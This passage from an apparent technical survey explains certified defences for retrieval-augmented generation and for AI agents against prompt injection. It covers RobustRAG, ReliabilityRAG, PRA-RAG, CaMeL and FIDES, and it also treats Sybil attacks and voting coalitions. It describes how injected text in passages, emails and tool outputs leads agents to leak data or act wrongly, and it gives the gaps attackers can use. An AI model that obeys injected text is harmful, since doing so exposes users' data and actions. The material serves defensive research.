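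Whatever the attacker writes, the final prompt can contain only one of two keyword lists. The researchers run the model on both. If it answers Everest each time, this proves that no single inserted passage could have made the answer wrong. Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of lists, so the researchers count the certificate as failed if there are more than 15 borderline keywords.

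The certificate also has to fail if five or fewer passages, including the malicious one, produce an answer. The threshold is then at most 1, so the attacker can get any word into the final prompt. The published pseudocode checks only keywords from the clean answers, so software based on it needs a separate check for this case.

The token method has a similar proof. If "Everest" has a total of 6.2 across the nine clean passages and the runner-up has 1.1, one malicious passage can reduce the lead of 5.1 by at most 1, to 4.1. With η = 4, a clean lead above 5 always produces the leading token, and a lead of 3 or less always produces the model's own choice. Between those values, the attacker can determine which of the two appears, so the possible answers form a tree. The certified score is the score of the worst answer in that tree.

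Unlike Levine and Feizi's certificate for training data, these certificates require clean passages and a known correct answer, so developers can use them to test a system but not to tell a user whether a particular answer is safe.

### RobustRAG's results

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question dataset and 50 people for the biographies, and retrieved ten passages for each question or person with Google Search. The table gives the results for Llama 2. The certified column gives the score that the system is guaranteed to keep whatever one inserted passage contains. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which another model graded out of 100.

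| Task and method | No defence, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice (vote) | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| News, short answers (keywords) | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| News, short answers (tokens) | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (keywords) | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (tokens) | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies (keywords) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on short answers but by almost ten points on biographies, because a handful of keywords cannot capture everything in a paragraph. On the short news questions, Mistral-7B did slightly better than Llama 2, with 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy. It was right 72% of the time under both attacks the researchers tried, so those attacks were much weaker than the worst case the certificate allows for.

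These percentages belong to small models from 2023, and current models would need new tests. The counting argument applies to any model.

The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can rewrite one of the original passages, since that may remove the best evidence. Against this attacker, Mistral's certified accuracy on the short news questions fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with tokens. More than half of the multiple-choice answers were still certified against three inserted passages, but none were certified against five.

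RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten separate calls to the model do not take ten times as long, because each call processes only one passage.

### ReliabilityRAG keeps whole documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, describes a system that doesn't reduce documents to keywords. It also gets a separate answer from each document and drops the documents that produce "I don't know". A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers are all consistent. The main model reads those documents together and answers the question.

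Search rank breaks ties. If documents 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do 1, 2 and 5, but 3 contradicts 5, the program chooses the set that includes 3.

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are corrupt, this method selects exactly the honest ones. The proof assumes that honest documents are relevant and agree with one another. A second proof allows the checker to make errors but requires at least four-fifths of the documents to be honest. The chance of selecting a corrupt document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

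With eight honest documents, the second proof requires the checker to find a contradiction between two honest answers (a false alarm) less than 6.25% of the time, and the limit gets stricter as documents are added. The checker that Shen and colleagues used was wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test, though only some of those errors would be false contradictions. In simulations with ten documents and a 5% false alarm rate, the method generally withstood up to three corrupt documents.

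The next table gives scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a malicious instruction.

| Task and defence | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, none | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| News, RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| News, ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies, none | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

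ReliabilityRAG preserved almost all of the quality of the biographies. With Mistral-7B, it increased the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

However, the last step joins the selected documents in one prompt, so a malicious document that gets through the filter can influence the model as much as it could in ordinary RAG. An attacker might also write a document that leads the model to a correct answer when read alone but a false one when read with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover this attack. RobustRAG is safer here because its final prompt contains only keywords that several answers share.

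### Giving more weight to higher-ranked documents

Searching for the largest consistent set becomes slow with many documents. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues instead draw 20 random samples of two documents, get an answer from each sample, and look for a consistent set among the 20 answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be selected than the one ranked just above it.

If corrupt documents hold a share η of the total weight, a sample of two documents is clean with probability (1 − η)². The guarantee requires most samples to be clean, so η must be below about 29%. The table applies the paper's formula to different attacks and assumes a perfect contradiction checker.

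| Corrupt documents | Share of weight | Chance that a sample is clean | Guaranteed chance of a clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 10.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% |
| Top 2 | 19.1% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Top 4 | 34.6% | 42.8% | None |
| Bottom 25 | 6.7% | 87.0% | 99.6% |

The guarantee fails if an attacker controls the four top-ranked documents, but it barely weakens if the attacker controls the 25 lowest-ranked. With far more than 20 samples, it could cover corruption of the 38 lowest-ranked documents.

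The system did worse than this in practice. With Mistral-7B, a malicious document at rank 1 ended up in the final selection for 61% of the news questions. The proof assumes that every honest document is relevant, but on average only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, depending on the dataset. Once the program drops the irrelevant documents, a malicious document at the top has a much larger share of the remaining weight.

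The attack succeeded on about 22% of news questions when the malicious document was ranked first and 1% when it was ranked 50th. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer less often when the malicious document was ranked first, but its overall accuracy was lower.

### PRA-RAG combines passages before the model answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the passages before the model answers, so the model generates only one answer. It represents each passage as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures the passage's meaning. From eight passages, the program forms all 56 possible groups of three. It then selects the most central group, the one that needs the smallest radius around it to include more than half of the groups. The model receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings instead of the text. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-mini do not accept embeddings, another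 model first turns the average back into words.

The method needs most groups to be clean. One corrupt passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee fails. The tests that Tan and colleagues describe as 20% poisoned had one corrupt passage in eight.

Clean groups must also lie close together, and every group that contains a corrupt passage must lie further out. Tan and colleagues first write that they do not assume strict separation, but in their appendix they treat it as necessary for selecting a clean group. If a false passage differs from an honest one by a single name, its group might lie too close to the clean groups to meet this condition.

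The guarantee limits how far the selected embedding can move but does not certify the answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average bound under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have no similarity by this measure, so an embedding within the bound could still have a very different meaning.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) explains that a simple vote at the retrieval stage would not give a certificate either. Voting can protect a single winner, but a search returns several passages, and the attack succeeds if a malicious passage is any one of them.

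In tests with one corrupt passage, PRA-RAG rarely gave the attacker's answer. The table compares it with RobustRAG's keyword method, as tested by Tan and colleagues. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several passages.

| Model and dataset | RobustRAG: correct | RobustRAG: attacker's answer | PRA-RAG: correct | PRA-RAG: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 66% | 9% | 62% | 1% |
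| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 56% | 24% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 40% | 8% | 49% | 1% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 31% | 10% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds for RobustRAG on short answers, so the comparison depends heavily on the set-up. PRA-RAG also slows down quickly as passages are added. With Mistral-7B, it took about 68 seconds to process sixteen passages, which form 560 groups. Testing a random 200 groups reduced this to about 11 seconds.

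### Questions that need several passages, or only one

Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace. Ordinary RAG can combine the two facts, but a model that reads each passage alone cannot answer from either.

Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also isolate small groups of passages instead of single ones. Using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy for Mistral-7B on the short news questions, but ten passages then provide only four votes. The loss on HotpotQA depended on the model. In Tan and colleagues' tests without an attack, ordinary RAG scored 55% with both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, while RobustRAG scored 57% with Mistral-7B and 44% with Vicuna-7B.

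Isolation does not help when only one source is correct. Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive this morning, and only one of the ten passages mentions it. If the other nine name the previous chief executive, RobustRAG's threshold is 2, so the new name does not reach the final prompt. ReliabilityRAG also chooses the nine that agree, even if the passage with the new name ranks first, because rank only breaks ties between sets of equal size.

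If the other nine passages produce "I don't know", RobustRAG uses the remaining passage's answer, even if that passage is malicious. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a system that avoids this risk by treating evidence from a single document as insufficient, so it also rejects correct answers that only one document supports.

Publication dates could help in the chief executive example, but attackers can fake them. One attack that Tan and colleagues tested presents the correct answer as outdated.

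Some questions also have more than one right answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Performance fell as the number of false documents grew. With three false documents, a majority vote would choose the false answer, since each correct answer would get only one vote. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could look for several consistent sets of highly ranked documents and present each view, or ask the user what they meant.

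### One publisher with several passages

All three guarantees are stated in terms of passages or documents, but a publisher can have several pages in the top ten results, and a system that splits long pages may retrieve several passages from one of them. Xiang and colleagues argue that few malicious passages will appear because an attacker is unlikely to control all of the top-ranked websites, but an attacker needs far fewer sites than that.

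With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword threshold is at most 2, so two pages from the same publisher are always enough to put a false name into the final prompt. The prompt lists "Everest" and "Fuji" alphabetically, without showing that eight passages supported "Everest" and only two supported "Fuji". Raising the threshold would keep "Fuji" out, but it would also remove more correct keywords. Two passages are also enough to break PRA-RAG's guarantee when there are eight in total.

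A developer could group passages by website before isolating them, so that each site had one vote, much as FLCert groups training data by contributor. Someone who runs several websites could still get several votes, and networks of sites that publish the same claims are a wider problem.

### Whether search rank makes the system safer

Shen and colleagues argue that rank is a useful sign of reliability because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation of their results. If an attacker can easily reach rank 40 but not rank 1, giving less weight to lower ranks removes the easiest attacks. Xiang and colleagues instead assume an attacker can manipulate rank, so their guarantee holds wherever the malicious passage appears.

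In their experiments, Shen and colleagues placed malicious documents at chosen ranks and did not test how hard it would be for an attacker to reach those ranks. They also reordered Google's results with a model that scores relevance to the question. A false page can be highly relevant, and Tan and colleagues assume that attackers know exactly how the retriever works, since many retrievers are public. In a system that ranks only by relevance, weighting by rank could give the most influence to the text that an attacker has best tailored to the question.

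Rank is a better guide if it reflects something hard to fake, such as a site's long-standing reputation. Even then, weighting by rank gives the top results more influence. Under the 50-document scheme, the first result has about 10% of the weight instead of an equal share of 2%, so an attacker who reaches first place gains about five times as much influence.

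## Limiting what a tool's output can decide

RobustRAG protects an answer by comparing ten passages, but an AI agent often gets what it needs from a single email, web page or tool reply. When there is no other source to compare, the developer has to limit what the source can send or what the agent can do after reading it.

The main threat is *prompt injection*, where text that an agent reads for information acts as an instruction. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and may follow commands in either. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this on three agents with no defence. Injected text made a calendar agent reveal private details in 63% of email threads, and it made a bug-fixing agent create an unwanted file in 98.9% of runs.

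Developers can train models to ignore such text or use filters to detect it, but neither is guaranteed to work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates do not help here either, because they cover poisoned training data, not the text an agent reads while it works.

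### Bounds on type, range and effect

A bound on *type* restricts the form of an answer. One model reads the untrusted text and may return only a yes or no, a number, or an item from a fixed list. A second model, which chooses the actions, sees only that answer. Jacob and colleagues argue that such values cannot contain an instruction.

A bound on *range* keeps a number within an interval. In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, a separate model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The buying agent receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. One corrupted score usually moves a median very little. Limits on type and range work best together, because a whole number of unlimited length could encode an entire paragraph.

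A bound on *effect* restricts which actions the data can influence, whatever it contains. For example, an agent might be allowed to read any web page but lose access to its email tool as soon as it reads one.

### Counting the possible outcomes

Suppose a tool's output can take N different values. If the user's request, the other data and any random choices stay the same, each value leads to exactly one continuation, so the source can select among at most N. An output of b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, which gives

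number of possible continuations ≤ 2ᵇ

A yes-or-no answer is one bit and allows two continuations. A choice among four labels is two bits and allows four. The two review scores have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or just under seven bits. The count has to include every outcome the source can cause. If the reading model sometimes returns none of the four labels and the agent reacts differently when that happens, there are five outcomes.

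The same arithmetic limits how much information an output can leak. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program's output can carry no more information about a secret input than the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Suppose the reading model sees a four-digit PIN beside some malicious text, and an outsider can observe its yes-or-no answers. Each answer reveals at most one bit. Identifying one of the 10,000 possible PINs takes about 13.3 bits, so 14 answers could be enough to reveal it.

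Even a one-bit output can do harm, for example if "yes" means paying a bill. But if a tool can return only a few possible outputs, a developer can examine in advance what the system could do after each one. This is easy for four outputs and impossible for a paragraph of free text.

### An email sorter with four labels

In one design for an agent that sorts incoming email, a model with no tools reads one message at a time and returns one of four labels. An ordinary program then acts on the label.

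| Label | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Urgent | Sends an alert to the user's phone |
| Invoice | Copies the message to the accounts department |
| Newsletter | Moves the message to an archive |
| Other | Leaves the message in the inbox |

Whatever a malicious email contains, the program can do only one of these four things with it. It cannot delete other messages, write a reply or send anything to an outside address.

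The email can still get the wrong label. An advertisement might contain text that makes the model return "urgent", and a fake bill might reach the accounts department as an "invoice", though a convincing one would get there without any hidden instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. A malicious file can make the agent mark it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by replacing the file with a real invoice.

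The limit also depends on the model reading each email separately, so that a malicious email can influence only its own two-bit label. If the model read 100 emails together and returned 100 labels, one malicious email could influence all 200 bits, and might send an urgent message from a hospital to the archive.

Honest senders face the same restriction. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved and asks the agent to tell the other guests, the sorter can mark the message as urgent but cannot pass on the news.

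### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The email sorter uses another design, in which separate models each process one item and return a restricted answer.

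A more flexible design, *plan-then-execute*, has the agent list its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email. The tools in the plan also have to be narrow, because if they include general commands for finding and moving files, injected text might still cause the agent to copy sensitive files to a public drive.

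CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, replaces the list with a program and keeps track of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
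3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes to the interpreter, not to the planning model.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and these records, and then allows or refuses the call.

In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and emails Bob the time of a meeting. A malicious message cannot add a step to this program, but it can make the second model return someone else's address. The fifth step is meant to catch this. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the email, but it would also block it if the address were correct.

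### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both.

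When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also read the data itself, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. A policy might allow an important action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it was trusted. Another might allow a message only if all its recipients are permitted to read its contents.

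Restricted answers make these rules less rigid. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The isolated model reads the emails and returns yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. A policy can then allow the calendar tool, because the emails contributed only one bit to the decision to use it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

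The one-bit limit covers only the decision to create an event. The date, guests and description can carry much more information, so a malicious email could still determine them unless another policy restricts those fields.

### Which actions stay out of reach

Dongol precisely defines what such systems can guarantee about leaks. The definition compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary one. An assistant whose job is to send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore count as secure, even though it gives out personal information.

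Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if the system withdraws every tool an injection could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single tool call and that the secrets do not affect when the model obeys it. Withdrawing the tools later is not enough. If the agent reads a malicious email and the system removes the sending tool only just before the agent opens a secret file, the injection may already have sent out private data from an earlier session.

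Human approval can fail in a similar way. If a user approves the next message but the approval isn't tied to its exact wording, an injected instruction can cause a different message to be sent under that approval. Dongol also notes that a system refusing every tool call is perfectly secure by this definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

*CapLite* (2026) commits the agent to its *write* actions, such as sending and paying, before it reads any results. Injected text cannot add a write action or redirect a payment to an account the user did not name, but it can still change what the agent looks up, some dates and times, and the final answer. The remaining write actions stop at the first refusal or error, so an attacker who can cause an error might leave a task half finished.

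None of these systems guarantees that a returned value is true. Costa and colleagues note that if an agent summarises several emails, one of them could cause the summary to be empty. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a reading agent that passed structured summaries to an acting agent. Injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. The acting agent did not act on it, but a person who reads such a summary might.

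### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the standard benchmark for these defences, with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Its four simulated settings are office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used it to test FIDES with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the percentage that are *data-dependent*, meaning the right steps depend on what the tools return.

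| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

Compared with an ordinary agent, FIDES lost about 46 points in banking and Slack, where over 40% of tasks are data-dependent, but only 16 in office work, where few are. Travel is an exception, partly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

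Of the attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with policies. The second result depends on what counts as success, because AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES that Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them. Across all the systems, they excluded attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, actions that their policies allowed, and attempts that the policies had blocked.

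Later tests also show a large drop in the number of tasks agents complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's published code in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent choose each step as it works, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of the label checks alone. Turning them on in an agent that already planned in advance lowered its completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0% and reduced successful attacks to zero.

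These comparisons may exaggerate how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness, because many agents already depend on human approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read information by itself but asks the user to approve other tool calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only the tasks that an agent can finish without asking anyone. By this measure, the limits let the agent do more by itself. With the o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES finished 50.1% and Prudentia, a version that tells the planning model about the policies in advance, finished 59.1%.

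Finding no successful attacks on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than a proof, because the benchmark uses relatively simple attacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks, for a system that restricts what each agent may do. The system completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks under attack, with a simulated person approving some actions.

### When the next step depends on the text

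Some tasks, including several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, require an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES has opened the file, its policies block the resulting payment. They must do so even if the file is genuine, because FIDES's labels record where the instructions came from, not whether they are right.

If a supplier really has changed banks but the only notice is an email with the new account number, a policy that accepts account numbers only from trusted sources will refuse the payment, just as it would if a thief had sent the email. The user can resolve this by phoning the supplier, which adds a second source.

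How much a restricted answer loses depends on the task. Jacob and colleagues compared their three agents with and without the limits:

| Agent | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Attacks on the limited agents never succeeded. A list of time slots contains nearly everything a calendar agent needs from an email. But bug reports often explain in ordinary prose what went wrong, and the bug-fixing agent didn't receive that explanation because it was given only categories, file numbers and line numbers.

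A developer can instead have the planner prepare for every possibility, but this makes the plans very long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On AgentDojo, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. For computer use, the main version needed 41.1 and 39.7, because the planner could not know in advance what would be on the screen.

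Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can mark the whole email as trusted instead of approving ten actions. This saves time but removes the limit on the email's influence, so if the user overlooks an instruction hidden among the jobs, the agent can act on it without asking again.

### How the bits add up

If an agent asks a source k questions and each answer has b bits, the source can select among up to 2ᵏᵇ continuations. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million. Bits from different tools add up in the same way. An attacker who controls three tools that return one, two and seven bits can select among up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 continuations, compared with 128 for the seven-bit tool alone. Retries also count if the source can cause them.

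A structured answer can contain more bits than it appears to. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent receives a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry gives a file number, one of eight roles, a first line and a last line. In a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines, an entry holds up to 12 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 35 bits. Ten entries hold up to 350 bits, about as many as 44 characters of plain text. No developer could check how the agent would continue from each of up to 2³⁵⁰ possible lists, so safety depends on the second model treating the numbers as numbers. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists so that an attacker cannot use them to spell out a message.

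The type labels in FIDES do not track how much information a source has supplied in total. Two yes-or-no answers combined get the same type label as one, so a policy that accepts one such answer would also accept twenty. A developer could add a budget that counts the bits from each source and blocks important actions once the source has used up its allowance. However, honest sources would also use up their allowances, and the agent could then no longer act on their corrections.

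The budget would also have to last as long as the agent's memory. If a bit budget restarted with each request, a source whose answers remained in memory could gain more influence with each new one. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves the details of a malicious invoice on Monday and uses them when the user asks it to pay on Tuesday. Their system keeps the original labels on stored data, so the account number saved on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday. In tests with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and the label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

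## What happens when sources coordinate

A cap on each account, passage or tool does little to restrain someone who controls hundreds of them. That person can create the extra ones or recruit other people to act together. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a trusted authority to check identities, one party can appear as many, except under conditions that large networks almost never meet.

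### One party with many identities

Douceur considers a network in which computers can identify one another only through messages. Each computer uses an identifier that persists across messages, such as a cryptographic key, and anyone can create as many keys as they like. Two identities can directly prove that they belong to different computers only by doing something that one computer could not do alone. For example, a website could send every new identity a puzzle that takes a minute of computing and allow one minute for the answer.

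Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 50 participants. A harder puzzle would exclude the weakest participant.
- If the website tests identities at different times, an attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of identities.
- If the website accepts anyone whom q existing members vouch for, attackers who hold q identities can vouch for any number of false ones. Tournesol limits how much trust an account can pass on for this reason.
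- If members run their own tests at different times, even a weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that gives the attacker 100 identities.

False identities quickly change who controls a vote. If each attacker runs ten accounts and everyone else runs one, attackers who make up one-eleventh of the people hold half the votes.

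Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign those addresses. Douceur warns that the network could lose its protection against one party posing as many if those organisations changed their practices for unrelated reasons.

### How 1% of voters can win a majority vote

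Suppose that 10,001 people vote yes or no, and that each honest voter is equally likely to choose either. One voter decides the result only if the other 10,000 split exactly in half. The probability of this is

C(10,000, 5,000) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ √(2 / (π × 10,000)) ≈ 0.8%

where C(10,000, 5,000) is the number of ways to choose 5,000 people from 10,000.

Now suppose 100 people agree to vote yes. A majority takes 5,001 votes, so they need 4,901 more from the 9,901 honest voters. The honest voters supply 4,950.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √9,901 / 2, or about 49.8. The coalition therefore loses only if the honest yes votes fall at least one standard deviation below their average, and it wins about 84% of the time.

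| Voters who agree to vote yes | Share of all voters | Chance that yes wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 1% | 84% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |
| 300 | 3% | 99.9% |

In general, a coalition of √n voters wins about 84% of the time. Among a million voters, such a coalition has 1,000 members, or 0.1% of the total. Capping every group at 1% of the votes would therefore protect a large vote less than a small one, much as a percentage cap on training data protects less as the dataset grows.

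The coalition's success depends on the honest voters being evenly split. If each had a 48% chance of voting yes, 100 colluders would win less than 0.2% of the time.

Mathematicians call the 0.8% a voter's influence. It is the voter's *chance of being decisive*, averaged over random votes. In the worst case, when the other votes are tied, one vote decides the outcome. The limits below apply to the average.

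### Limits on every voting rule

Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, studied how players can produce a fair random bit together when some of them may cheat. They found rules that resist dishonest players significantly better than majority voting does.

One rule divides the voters into small groups, now usually called tribes. The result is yes if every member of at least one tribe votes yes. With 7,100 voters in 710 tribes of ten, yes wins about half the time. A voter is decisive only if the other nine members of the tribe all vote yes and no other tribe is unanimous, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Under majority voting, a voter would be decisive about 0.9% of the time.

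Ten people in the same tribe can guarantee a yes. Guaranteeing a no takes 710 people, one from each tribe. So a rule can give each voter very little power and still be easy for the right coalition to control.

Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (1988), proved that no rule can do much better for individual voters. If a yes-or-no rule is balanced, meaning that each result is equally likely when everyone votes at random, at least one voter's chance of being decisive is at least

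c × log n / n

where c is a constant. The tribes rule comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The theorem also limits how well a voting rule can resist coalitions. Suppose an attacker fixes the vote of the person most likely to be decisive at yes. If an extra yes vote can never turn a yes into a no, this raises the probability of yes by half that person's chance of being decisive. The theorem then applies to the remaining voters, so the attacker can repeat the step. Each step adds an amount of order log n / n, so a coalition of order n / log n voters can make yes almost certain. The coalition's share of the voters is of order 1 / log n, which shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows.

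In 1993, Miklós Ajtai and Linial proved that more resistant rules exist, coming close to this limit. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) states that under these rules, a coalition of up to c × n / (log n)² voters can change the probability of either result only by a small chosen amount. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether a better rule exists.

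The next table applies these formulas to a million voters. It omits the constants, which could change the figures considerably, so it shows only how the limits compare.

| Coalition | Formula | Size among a million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a majority vote 84% of the time | √n | 1,000 |
| Has little effect under an Ajtai-Linial rule | n / (log n)² | 5,200 |
| Can control any balanced rule | n / log n | 72,000 |

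The general limit on coalitions depends on these assumptions:

- There are two possible results, and both are reasonably likely before the coalition acts.
- Everyone votes once, in a single round, with a yes or a no.
- Honest votes are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no.
- The attacker knows the rule and chooses whom to corrupt before the vote. The theorem proves that some coalition of the stated size can succeed, and other coalitions of the same size may fail.
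- The coalition can see the honest votes before casting its own. This gives it no advantage if an extra yes can never hurt yes, because its members can simply all vote yes.

### When the assumptions change

AI systems often combine scores or text instead of yes-or-no votes, and longer messages can make one result much harder to force. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani give an example in which each of n voters picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is yes only if nobody picks 0. Honest voters, who pick at random, produce a yes about 37% of the time. Any one voter can force a no by picking 0, but a small coalition can barely raise the chance of a yes because it cannot stop the others from picking 0.

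As a graduate student, Ehud Friedgut realised that this example disproved a published claim about coalitions. In 2004 he conjectured that some small coalition can always force at least one of the two results. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved this in September 2026, with coalitions of order n / √(log n). *Small Influential Coalitions* (Friedgut, 2026) then gave a simpler proof that lowers the coalition size to order n / log n. ChatGPT-6 Astra found the simpler proof after Friedgut gave it the earlier one and suggested which tools to use.

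The new proof assumes that each voter, with a small probability ρ, picks either the lowest or the highest value. Gradually shifting these extreme votes from the lowest value to the highest can raise the probability of yes by at most 1 in total. At some point during this shift, the voters' chances of being decisive must therefore sum to at most 1/ρ. An earlier theorem of Friedgut's implies that such a rule depends almost entirely on a small group of voters, who can force one of the outcomes. To make this work in the original vote, the proof enlarges the group by at most about 2ρn voters, who always pick the extreme that favours that outcome. When ρ is of order 1 / log n, the whole coalition is of order n / log n.

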